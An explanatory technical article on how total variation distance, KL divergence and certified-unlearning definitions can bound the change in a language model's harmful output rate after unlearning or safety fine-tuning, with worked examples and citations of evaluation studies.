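# Bounding how far unlearning or safety fine-tuning can shift the probability of harmful outputs

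## What is being bounded, and the measures of difference used

A divergence bound on harmful output is a mathematical limit on how much the probability of harmful answers from a language model can change when developers modify the model. Developers routinely modify models after the main training, for example to remove dangerous knowledge or to make the model decline requests it used to answer. They usually check the result with a list of test prompts, which covers only the harms that somebody thought to include. A divergence bound is instead calculated from a single measure of how much the model's answers changed overall, and it limits the change in the probability of any particular kind of answer.

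Every such bound involves two models. The updated model, the one after unlearning or safety fine-tuning, has output distribution P1. The comparison model has output distribution P0. The simplest comparison model is the original model before the update, but a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data can also serve.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model draws one of them, appends it to the text, and the model assigns probabilities again. As Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, set out, multiplying these conditional probabilities together gives the probability of a whole answer y of m tokens:

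P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A model's probability of giving a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. For each prompt, the model thus defines a distribution over all possible answers. This distribution is too large to write out, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length, but anyone who can run the model can sample from it.

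Whether a model answers a prompt harmfully seldom has a yes-or-no answer. A rule or a judge labels each pair of prompt and answer as harmful or not, and H is the set of pairs labeled harmful. H is an event in the sense of probability theory, and its probability for a stated distribution of prompts is the harmful output rate, written p0 for the comparison model and p1 for the updated one. The rate is an average, so 1% can mean that one prompt in a hundred always draws a harmful answer, or that every prompt draws one in 1% of tries.

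Many evaluations miss this because they use greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step and so yields one answer per prompt. Scholten and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model after other researchers had tried to remove all its knowledge of Harry Potter. The removal looked complete under greedy decoding, but under sampling the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The true probability may exceed 10% for fewer questions, because an upper limit is meant to err on the high side. Sampling also produced more toxic answers than greedy decoding in all three models they tested on harmful requests. On a benchmark of made-up author biographies, however, the greedy score matched the sampled average for two unlearning methods, and only the spread between samples revealed that some answers leaked much more than others.

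Refusals vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the token draws are. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts drew a mixture of labels (refuse, partly comply, comply) over the 20 runs. Changing the temperature changes the distribution itself, so results at a fixed temperature are cleaner. At a temperature of 1.0, the label still changed across five seeds for 12.6–23.6% of prompts. Part of this variation is noise from the language model used as the judge. For one of the models at temperature zero, the judge alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose label changed.

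The probability of a harmful output can be small. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts to which several models gave a harmless, non-refusing answer under greedy decoding. When the same models sampled at the very high temperature of 2.0, a panel of judges labelled 0.72–1.40% of the answers harmful. At these rates, a handful of samples per prompt would usually contain no harmful answers.

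### What unlearning and safety fine-tuning do

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the effect of certain data, knowledge or behaviour. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes an early method for language models. It uses gradient ascent, which adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make a set of harmful example answers less likely, whereas ordinary training makes example answers more likely. After about 1,000 batches of gradient ascent alone, a small model called OPT-1.3B had stopped giving harmful answers, but it also answered ordinary factual questions with gibberish. Yao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the original model on ordinary prompts. With the penalty, harmful answers to the unlearned prompts fell from 47–54% to 1–6% across three models, and answers to ordinary prompts kept roughly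 their old quality, as scored by a separate model. The penalty did not apply to the harmful prompts, where the aim was to move away from the original model, and many of the new answers to those prompts were blank or nonsensical.

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make harmful answers less likely. Developers train the model on examples of good replies or on people's preferences between replies, or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a score for each sampled reply. The result is usually a stock refusal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, and in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that the Qwen2.5 model gave to one set of harmful prompts opened with the same few words. This training, too, can damage the model's existing abilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent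 Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that developers typically respond with a limited KL budget, which caps how far the model can move from its starting point, by the measure defined below. A KL penalty discourages movement without capping it, so its use in training doesn't show how far the finished model has moved.

### Total variation distance and KL divergence

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. For a finite list of answers it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

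TV(P0, P1) = max over events A of |P0(A) − P1(A)| = ½ Σ |P0(y) − P1(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that if TV is 0.01, samples from the two models can be paired so that the two samples in a pair are identical 99% of the time. Equivalently, someone who sees a single answer, equally likely to come from either model, can name its source correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

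KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first:

KL(P1‖P0) = Σ P1(y) log [P1(y) / P0(y)]

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It also depends on the order of the distributions. KL(P1‖P0) is the average of log(P1/P0) over the updated model's answers, and KL(P0‖P1) is the average of log(P0/P1) over the comparison model's answers.

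To illustrate both measures, suppose a model has only one prompt and three possible answers. Safety fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal from 0.70 to 0.90 and lowers that of a harmful answer from 0.10 to 0.01.

| Answer | P0 | P1 | Change | Term in KL(P1‖P0) | Term in KL(P0‖P1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.226 | −0.176 |
| Harmless answer | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.072 | +0.160 |
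| Harmful answer | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.09 | −0.023 | +0.230 |
| Whole distribution | 1 | 1 | TV = 0.20 | 0.131 nats | 0.214 nats |

TV is half of 0.20 + 0.11 + 0.09, which is 0.20. The event that attains it is the refusal.

The two KL divergences differ by more than half, mainly because of the harmful answer. Its probability fell tenfold, a log ratio of about 2.3. In KL(P0‖P1), that ratio has a weight of 0.10, the comparison model's probability of the harmful answer, and the weighted ratio is the largest term in the sum. In KL(P1‖P0), its weight is only 0.01. If the updated model never gave the harmful answer, and its probabilities were 0.90, 0.10 and 0, TV would still be 0.20 and KL(P1‖P0) would be only 0.157 nats, but KL(P0‖P1) would be infinite because it includes the logarithm of 0.10 divided by zero.

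Training methods differ in which order they use. Yao and colleagues penalised KL(P0‖P1), token by token along reference answers to ordinary prompts, because that order pushes the updated model to keep assigning probability to everything the original could produce. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses the other order. A KL value reported without its order is therefore ambiguous, and in the example above the two orders differ by 0.08 nats.

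TV directly measures differences in the probabilities of events, but KL is more practical for language models. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum, over token positions, of the expected KL divergence between the next-token distributions, and a model's next-token probabilities are easy to read off. Price and colleagues attribute KL's popularity for comparing language models largely to this chain rule, which TV lacks.

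### A limit on every event at once

Since TV is a maximum over events, a TV of 0.20 means that no event's probability changed by more than 20 percentage points. In the example, the probability of the refusal changed by the full 20 points and that of the harmful answer by 9. The bound applies to every event without anyone having to name it in advance, so the same measurement covers weapon-making instructions as scored by a strict or a lenient judge, and a kind of harm that no test set contains. A list of test prompts, however long, cannot provide this coverage when scored by one judge.

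KL divergence gives the same sort of guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, by which TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, in either order. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) states the inequality as a limit on |P(A) − Q(A)| for every event A. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits any shift to 10 percentage points, since half of 0.02 is 0.01, and its square root is 0.10. If the comparison model's harmful output rate was 3%, the updated model's is at most 13%. The limit can be larger than the actual shift, as in the three-answer example, where a KL divergence of 0.131 nats gives a limit of about 26 points and the largest shift was 20.

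Whether a 10-point bound is reassuring depends on the starting rate. The rates in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* are around 1%, so the bound would allow a rise to about 11%, which few developers would call safe.

Because TV covers every event, it also counts differences in the answers that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose a model opens nearly all its refusals with the same apology, and an update's only effect is to replace that apology with another polite formula. On prompts that the model almost always refuses, TV would be close to 1, even though the harmful output rate would not have changed. A small TV therefore rules out a large change in the harmful output rate, but a large TV does not show that the rate has changed.

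The bound covers every event only on the prompts used to measure the difference. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to analyse a safety fine-tuning method, but states that its analysis does not establish that what the training preserves on one distribution of prompts is also preserved on another.

### Change, level and capability

A small distance limits how far the harmful output rate can have moved, but does not by itself show that the current rate is low. If the original model gives harmful answers 30% of the time and TV is 0.01, the updated model gives them at least 29% of the time, so it is dangerous even though the guarantee is tight. An upper bound on the updated model's rate, p1, also requires the comparison model's rate, p0, because p1 is at most p0 + TV.

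The experiments of Yao and colleagues show the opposite combination, a low harmful output rate after a large change. Unlearning reduced the rate by 41 to 53 percentage points. The probability of an event can't differ between two models by more than the TV between them, so on those prompts TV between the original and unlearned models must have been at least about 0.4, subject to the sampling error of a 200-prompt test. Any update that fixes a badly behaved model must also move it far from the original on harmful prompts, so no guarantee based on a small distance from the original can apply. Evidence that the updated model's harmful output rate is low has to come from counting harmful outputs or from closeness to another model that people already have reason to trust.

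P1 describes only what the model produces as it stands, so it doesn't show whether the capability is still in the weights. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few examples restored supposedly unlearned knowledge, and they argue that a model may also rebuild such knowledge from harmless facts it has kept. Such fine-tuning creates a new model, and a bound between P0 and P1 doesn't limit that model's distribution.

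## Choosing the comparison model, the prompts and the harmful event

The updated model's harmful output rate lies between p0 − TV and p0 + TV whichever comparison model supplies P0, but how to interpret that range depends on which model is chosen. The table uses invented harmful output rates and a TV of 0.03 throughout.

| Comparison model (P0) | p0 | Range for p1 | What the range establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
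| Original model | 8% | 5–11% | The update changed the rate little, for better or worse |
| Model trusted to be safe | 0.5% | 0–3.5% | Little harm remains |
| Retrained model | 6% | 3–9% | The unwanted data has little effect left on the outputs |

### The original model and a trusted model

When the comparison model is the original model, a small distance rules out a large improvement as well as a large deterioration, so it is desirable only on prompts that the update was meant to leave alone. Suppose a developer removes a model's knowledge of one dangerous topic and worries that the removal has made the model more willing to help with fraud. A small TV distance on fraud-related prompts rules out a large increase in the probability of harmful answers, whatever form they take.

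When P0 is a trusted model, the ceiling on the remaining harm is only as good as the evidence about that model's rate of harmful outputs. If testing shows only that this rate is below 1%, the ceiling in the table rises from 3.5% to 4%.

Suitable trusted models are hard to find because they must be safe and also resemble the updated model in their ordinary answers, down to the wording. A program that answers every prompt with the same refusal has a p0 of zero, but a useful model differs from it on almost every ordinary prompt, so TV is close to 1 and the ceiling is close to 100%. An earlier version of the same model is the most likely candidate. If a model has already passed thorough safety tests and its developer then makes it unlearn some copyrighted text, the original is the trusted model, and a single measurement bounds both the change and the remaining harm.

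### The retrained model and certified unlearning

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) calls a model retrained without the data to be forgotten the accepted gold standard for forgetting, because data that a model never saw cannot have shaped it. But Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that random seeds control the initial weights and the order of the training data, so each retraining run ends with slightly different weights. The formal definition of success therefore compares two distributions over models.

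Let D be the training data, F the part to be forgotten (the forget set), A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. U achieves (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every D, every F and every set T of possible models,

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ T] + δ

Here D∖F is the training data without the forget set. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is the additional absolute difference allowed. If both are zero, unlearning gives exactly the same distribution of models as retraining. If only ε is zero, the conditions reduce to the TV distance between the two distributions of models being at most δ.

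The definition concerns models, and it takes a short argument to reach harmful answers. Write h(θ) for the harmful output rate of one particular model θ. For any threshold t, the models whose rate exceeds t form a set, so the first condition applies to that set:

Pr[h(unlearned model) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[h(retrained model) > t] + δ

The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, from t = 0 to t = 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds t. Integrating both sides gives

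p1 ≤ e^ε · p0 + δ

where p0 is the retrained model's harmful output rate. This is an instance of a general rule that Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, state for any function of a model, deterministic or random: if two random models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, so are the results of processing them in the same way. Drawing a prompt, sampling an answer and having a judge label it is one such process. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and a retrained rate of 1%, the unlearned rate is at most about 1.2%.

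Both rates are averages over the randomness of training and sampling, so the single model a developer releases can have a harmful output rate above p1. The inequality before integration is more useful for that model. With the same ε and δ, if one retraining run in a thousand would produce a model with a harmful output rate above 5%, at most about two unlearning runs in a thousand would. Hsu and colleagues show that the guarantee can weaken further in a comparison of two particular models, one from each procedure.

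Papers also differ in their choice of comparison model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning algorithm with nothing to forget. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) points out that an algorithm could satisfy this kind of definition by ignoring its inputs and always returning the same distribution of models, so the paper also requires the algorithm to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to forget. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires only that the unlearned model match the output of some reference algorithm run on the remaining data. In each case, p0 is the harmful output rate of the comparison model, which may not be an ordinary retrained model.

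Proofs of such guarantees require conditions that language models do not meet. Basaran and colleagues work with classifiers and assume a strongly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They calculate how far the unlearned weights can be from the retrained ones, then add enough random noise to hide the difference. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* states that existing certified guarantees do not transfer to full-parameter language models.

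An unlearned model can still be compared with a retrained one by its outputs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow closeness to be measured as a distance between behaviours, given a distribution of prompts and a decoding rule. TV distance or KL divergence between the models' answer distributions would qualify. However, the result depends partly on the retrained model's random seed. Retraining a second model with a different seed would show how much of the distance is due to chance.

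### Why a retrained model can still give harmful answers

Leaving examples out of the training data removes only what those examples added. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape classifier whose forget set holds one star and two circles. A model retrained without them misclassifies the star, because few other stars remain, but still recognises the two circles, because it learned from the remaining circles. By the same logic, if a language model could have learned to answer a dangerous question from other documents, it can still answer after perfectly unlearning one document.

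Yoon and colleagues, who defend retraining as the standard, accept that a retrained model may still answer when duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources of the same information remain. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model could produce a particular phone number even after every document containing it is removed, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also found that CommonCanvas, an image generator, could draw Mickey Mouse although its training data had no copyrighted pictures of the character, only personal photographs in which he appeared.

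The prompt can also supply the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, which is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. They could still use the information when it was provided in context, for example by a search tool. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A model retrained without a set of harmful dialogues may therefore still readily comply with harmful requests.

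Certified unlearning also sets a minimum for the unlearned model's probability of harmful output, which rises with the retrained model's probability. Integrating the second condition in the definition as before and rearranging gives p1 ≥ e^−ε · (p0 − δ). If the retrained model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, an unlearned model with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 must give them at least about 9% of the time, so a model that refused every request would not satisfy the definition.

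Triantafillou and colleagues propose a different reference for safety work, a model trained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, including examples outside the forget set. They would call matching that model "unlearning" and matching the usual retrained model "untraining". Their reference is much closer to what a safety team wants, but they acknowledge that it may be impossible to list every example of a behaviour, and that some general capabilities have no natural set of examples to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come near to such a reference for one area of biology, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using these models to test unlearning methods.

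### Matching retraining or controlling outputs

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should aim to match a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. In their example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and must later unlearn it. The developer's model could refuse every question from that dataset but keep the general reasoning ability it gained from the data. It would then pass a test that counts refusals, while a comparison with the retrained model on new mathematical problems could expose the remaining influence. This standard also doesn't require the developer to define harm.

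The main drawback of comparing against a retrained model is the need to retrain, which Yoon and colleagues concede is often infeasible for the largest models. They recommend an explicitly stated substitute, such as the last version saved before the unwanted data entered training. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that guarantees relative to an unknown and random retrained model are difficult to audit.

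Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject the retrained model as a target. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee against revealing it than a model that never saw the data and may reveal the facts regardless. Their alternative, (α, β)-output control, starts from a grading function that scores an output against a known correct output. An output counts as admitted if its score reaches a threshold. The unlearned model must meet two conditions:

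- on prompts from the data to be kept, it gives an admitted output with probability at least 1 − α;
- on prompts from the data to be forgotten, it gives a rejected output with probability at least β.

If the "correct" output to a forgotten prompt is the dangerous answer, the second condition caps the harmful output rate at 1 − β. Alkhatib and colleagues also suggest using a human or AI grader to score how toxic or biased an output is. If an output is admitted when this grader judges it harmless, the second condition as written requires harmful answers to the forgotten prompts. A safety team would instead have to require harmless answers on both sets of prompts.

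Their argument against retraining goes too far in claiming that even certified indistinguishability from a retrained model gives no guarantee about outputs. The (ε, δ) definition does carry over to outputs, as the derivation of p1 ≤ e^ε · p0 + δ shows. Their evidence comes from five image classifiers in which they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights. The change amounted to at most 2% of the weights' overall size, yet it altered between 24% and 99% of the predictions. This shows that a small distance between weights does not imply similar behaviour, but the (ε, δ) definition is a stronger condition. They are right to object that the retrained model may itself misbehave, because no bound relative to p0 can make p0 small.

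Output control gives users a number they can interpret, such as harmful content in at most 5% of answers, and needs no retrained model. However, it does not show what the model still contains. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information by adjusting the models' internal activity. Tests of outputs alone would have missed that information. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that output guarantees may not satisfy data-protection law and can fail when the prompts in use differ from those tested.

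The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Yoon and colleagues consider preventing disclosure valuable, and often sufficient when the aim is only to control outputs, but they want it called something else. Retraining is the appropriate comparison when there is a legal duty to delete data. Limiting harmful answers is a matter of output control, and a divergence bound helps with that only when P0 is a model with a low rate of harmful outputs.

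### The judge is part of the event

A bound on the probability of harmful outputs needs a rule for deciding which outputs are harmful. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget how to help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. Each answer defines a different event H. Changing the judge, its instructions, or the score above which an output counts as harmful also changes H.

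TV limits the change in the probability of all these events, but p0 is the trusted model's probability of just one of them. Suppose TV is 0.02, and the trusted model's harmful output rate is 1% under a lenient judge and 4% under a strict one. The updated model's rate is then at most 3% under the lenient judge and 6% under the strict one. It is an error to take p0 from the lenient judge and present 3% as a limit on the rate the strict judge would find.

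The bound still holds if the judge sometimes labels the same answer differently on different runs, as language models used for judging do. Let j(x, y) be the probability that the judge labels answer y to prompt x harmful. The harmful output rate is the average of j, and because j lies between 0 and 1, its averages under the two models differ by at most TV. This requires using the same judge with the same settings for both models, and the judge must not be told which model wrote an answer. The bound applies only to harm that the judge labels, so if the judge overlooks a type of harm, neither p0 nor the ceiling on p1 includes it.

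P0 and P1 also depend on the temperature, the maximum answer length, the standing instructions and any output filter, so a bound measured with one configuration does not necessarily apply to another.

### Prompts and answers as one joint draw

A harmful output rate is an average over prompts, so the distribution of prompts, Q, also has to be stated. The simplest way to include Q is to treat the prompt and answer as a single random draw, where a prompt x is drawn from Q and then an answer y is drawn from the model. The pair (x, y) has probability Q(x) P0(y | x) under the comparison model and Q(x) P1(y | x) under the updated model. The harmful event H is a set of such pairs, and p0 and p1 are its probabilities under these two joint distributions, so every inequality for events applies directly.

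The KL divergence between the joint distributions is

KL(P1‖P0) = Σ Q(x) P1(y | x) log [Q(x) P1(y | x) / (Q(x) P0(y | x))]

with the sum running over all pairs. Q(x) cancels inside the logarithm. Grouping the remaining terms by prompt leaves

KL(P1‖P0) = Σ Q(x) KL(P1(· | x)‖P0(· | x))

The joint KL is thus the average, over prompts, of the KL divergence between the two models' answers to each prompt. By the same grouping, the joint TV is the average of the TVs for the separate prompts. A random sample of prompts from Q is enough to estimate an average over prompts, so the probability of each prompt under Q isn't needed. The cancellation depends on both models receiving prompts from the same distribution. If people wrote different prompts for the updated model, the joint KL would include another term for the difference between the two prompt distributions.

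Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary, with a KL divergence of 0.001 nats between the two models' answers, and 5% are risky, with a divergence of 0.5 nats. The joint KL is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.026 nats, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the overall harmful output rate to about 11 percentage points. Applying the inequality to each group separately gives limits of 2.2 points for ordinary prompts and 50 points for risky ones, and their weighted average limits the overall change to about 4.6 points. This second limit is never looser than the first, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots.

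For the same two models, the limit is 4.6 points if Q is the whole mixture and 50 points if Q contains only the risky prompts. Each limit is correct for its own Q, but neither applies to the change on a single prompt.

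## Converting a KL divergence into limits on the harmful output rate

Turning a KL divergence into limits on the updated model's harmful output rate, p1, takes two steps. The first groups answers as harmful or harmless, which reduces each model's distribution over answers to two probabilities. The second finds which values of p1 the divergence allows. The bounds below share the first step and differ in the second.

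### Grouping answers into harmful and harmless

The binary KL is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no outcomes with probabilities a and b:

kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

The data-processing inequality says that processing samples from two distributions in the same way cannot increase the divergence between them. Labelling each answer harmful or harmless is one such process, so

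kl(p1‖p0) ≤ KL(P1‖P0)

To see why, let y stand for a prompt and its answer together. If y is harmful, its probability under the updated model is p1 times its probability among that model's harmful outputs, and the same holds for the comparison model with p0. The log ratio log[P1(y)/P0(y)] therefore splits into log(p1/p0) plus a log ratio that compares the two models' harmful outputs only with each other. Harmless outputs split in the same way. Averaging over the updated model's outputs gives

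KL(P1‖P0) = kl(p1‖p0) + p1 × (KL among harmful outputs) + (1 − p1) × (KL among harmless outputs)

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last two terms can only lower the total.

In the earlier three-answer example, fine-tuning cut the probability of the harmful answer from 0.10 to 0.01, and KL(P1‖P0) was 0.131 nats. The binary KL, kl(0.01‖0.10), accounts for 0.071 nats of this. The other 0.060 nats came from a shift towards refusals among the harmless answers. Someone who knows only the total has to allow for the possibility that all 0.131 nats came from a change in the probability of the harmful answer.

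The inequality also covers inconsistent judges and judges that give a graded score between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove that the binary KL between the two models' average scores is at most the full divergence. They draw a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each answer and count the answer as a "yes" if the number is no larger than the score, so the probability of a "yes" equals the average score. Since the number is drawn the same way under both models, it adds nothing to the divergence.

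Measured rates also give a minimum for the divergence, because KL(P1‖P0) cannot be smaller than kl(p1‖p0). *ThinkSafe* reports results for Qwen3-0.6B before and after several kinds of safety fine-tuning. One method, which trains the model to refuse without reasoning first, raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 5.2% to 83.6%. The binary KL between those rates is 2.03 nats, so the model's divergence from the original on those prompts must be at least that large, subject to sampling error. With *ThinkSafe*'s own method, refusals rose only to 6.4%, so the minimum is only 0.0014 nats. The model may still have moved further from the original, because its other answers may have changed.

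### Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound

The binary KL does not directly say how far p1 can be from p0. Pinsker's inequality replaces it with something simpler and smaller. Hold p0 fixed and treat kl(u‖p0) as a function of u. At u = p0 both the function and its slope are zero. Its second derivative, which measures how sharply it curves upward, is 1/[u(1 − u)]. Since u(1 − u) is never more than 1/4, the second derivative is never less than 4. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) integrates this from the minimum to obtain

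2(p1 − p0)² ≤ kl(p1‖p0) ≤ KL(P1‖P0)

and therefore

|p1 − p0| ≤ √(KL(P1‖P0)/2)

The same argument applies to every event, so it also bounds the total variation distance. Swapping p0 and p1 leaves the squared difference unchanged, so the inequality holds for the KL divergence in either direction, and anyone who has measured both can use the smaller.

From 2 nats on, Pinsker's inequality is vacuous, because it allows a change of 100 percentage points or more. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists it beside an alternative for large divergences, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound:

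TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

| KL (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.59 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber when the KL divergence is below 1.594 nats, and looser above that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). The Bretagnolle–Huber bound never reaches 1, because a finite KL(P1‖P0) means the updated model gives no answer that was impossible for the comparison model, so the two distributions must overlap.

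Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove another version, in which the change is at most 1 − 0.69e^(−KL). It becomes tighter than Pinsker's inequality at a slightly smaller divergence, about 1.34 nats, and limits the change to 0.91 at 2 nats. None of these limits helps much in practice. If the comparison model's harmful output rate is 1%, a limit of 91 percentage points still allows the updated model to give harmful answers 92% of the time. Divergences of this size are easy to reach because KL adds up over the tokens of an answer.

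### Solving for the harmful output rate

Pinsker's inequality and Bretagnolle–Huber ignore p0, which makes their limits much looser than necessary for a model that is seldom harmful. Pinsker's inequality uses 4 as the second derivative of the binary KL at every harmful output rate u, but the second derivative is 4 only at u = 50% and is about 101 at u = 1%. Moving a rate near 1% therefore takes far more divergence than the minimum given by Pinsker's inequality.

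We can avoid this by skipping the simplification and keeping every value of p1 for which kl(p1‖p0) ≤ K, where K is the measured KL(P1‖P0). These values form a single interval around p0, because the binary KL is zero at p0 and rises on both sides. No formula gives the ends of the interval, but a computer can find them quickly by bisection. To find the upper end, we start with the range from p0 to 1 and calculate kl(u‖p0) at its midpoint u. If the result exceeds K, we keep the lower half of the range, and otherwise we keep the upper half. Repeating this twenty times locates the end to within one millionth.

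This exact interval is never wider than Pinsker's. Because 2(p1 − p0)² ≤ kl(p1‖p0), any rate p1 that satisfies kl(p1‖p0) ≤ K also satisfies 2(p1 − p0)² ≤ K, and so lies within Pinsker's interval.

A halfway option keeps a simple formula but lets it depend on p0. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof of a result by Ordentlich and Weinberger, which replaces the 2 in Pinsker's inequality by

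φ(p0) = log[(1 − p0)/p0] / (1 − 2p0)

so that |p1 − p0| ≤ √(K/φ(p0)). At p0 = 1% the factor is 4.69. No larger factor works for every p1, because the inequality becomes an equality at p1 = 1 − p0, or 99% in this case. For smaller changes it still gives away a good deal, as the table for p0 = 1% shows.

| KL(P1‖P0) (nats) | Pinsker's ceiling on p1 | Ceiling using φ(p0) | Exact ceiling | Exact floor |
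|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.59% |
| 0.02 | 11% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 34% | 22% | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 66% | 58% | 0 |

At 0.02 nats, the exact calculation lowers the maximum possible rise from 10 percentage points to 2.6, without further measurement. But the resulting ceiling of 3.6% is still more than three times the starting rate, p0, of 1%, and when p0 is far below 1%, the ceiling can be a much larger multiple of it.

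Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses the binary KL to calculate how far a business user would have to push a commercial model before it changed its recommendation between two options. If the model favours one option 90% of the time, bringing it down to 50% takes 0.51 nats. Starting from 99% takes 1.61 nats, and from 99.9%, 2.76. Swapping the labels of the two outcomes doesn't change the binary KL, so these are also the smallest values of KL(P1‖P0) that would allow a harmful output rate of 10%, 1% or 0.1% to rise to 50%. Pinsker's inequality gives lower bounds of only 0.32, 0.48 and 0.50 nats, which barely differ between starting rates of 1% and 0.1%.

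### Why no better limit follows from KL and p0

No ceiling lower than the exact one can be derived from K and p0 alone, because an update can reach it. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every harmful answer by p1/p0 and that of every harmless answer by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). The harmful output rate becomes p1, but the relative probabilities within each group stay the same. The last two terms in the decomposition of KL(P1‖P0) are then zero, and the full divergence equals the binary KL.

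With p0 = 1% and K = 0.02, the factors are about 3.57 for harmful answers and 0.974 for harmless ones. The resulting model has a divergence of exactly 0.02 nats and a harmful output rate of 3.6%, so no valid upper bound based only on p0 and K can be lower than this rate.

When the rate is an average over prompts, the same two factors can apply to every prompt only if all prompts have the same harmful output rate, because an update changes the answers but not the distribution of prompts. Suppose instead that one prompt in a hundred always draws a harmful answer from the comparison model and the others never do. The average is still 1%, but no update with a finite KL(P1‖P0) can raise it, because a harmful answer to any of the other prompts has probability zero under the comparison model. Knowing the rate for each prompt can therefore lower the ceiling, but someone who knows only the average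 cannot rule out that every prompt has the same rate.

### The exact best reward for a KL budget

The same reweighting turns up in research on how much a model can gain from fine-tuning. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training that maximises a model's average reward minus λ times KL(P1‖P0), where the reward is a score for each answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution to this problem is already known:

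P1(y | x) = P0(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

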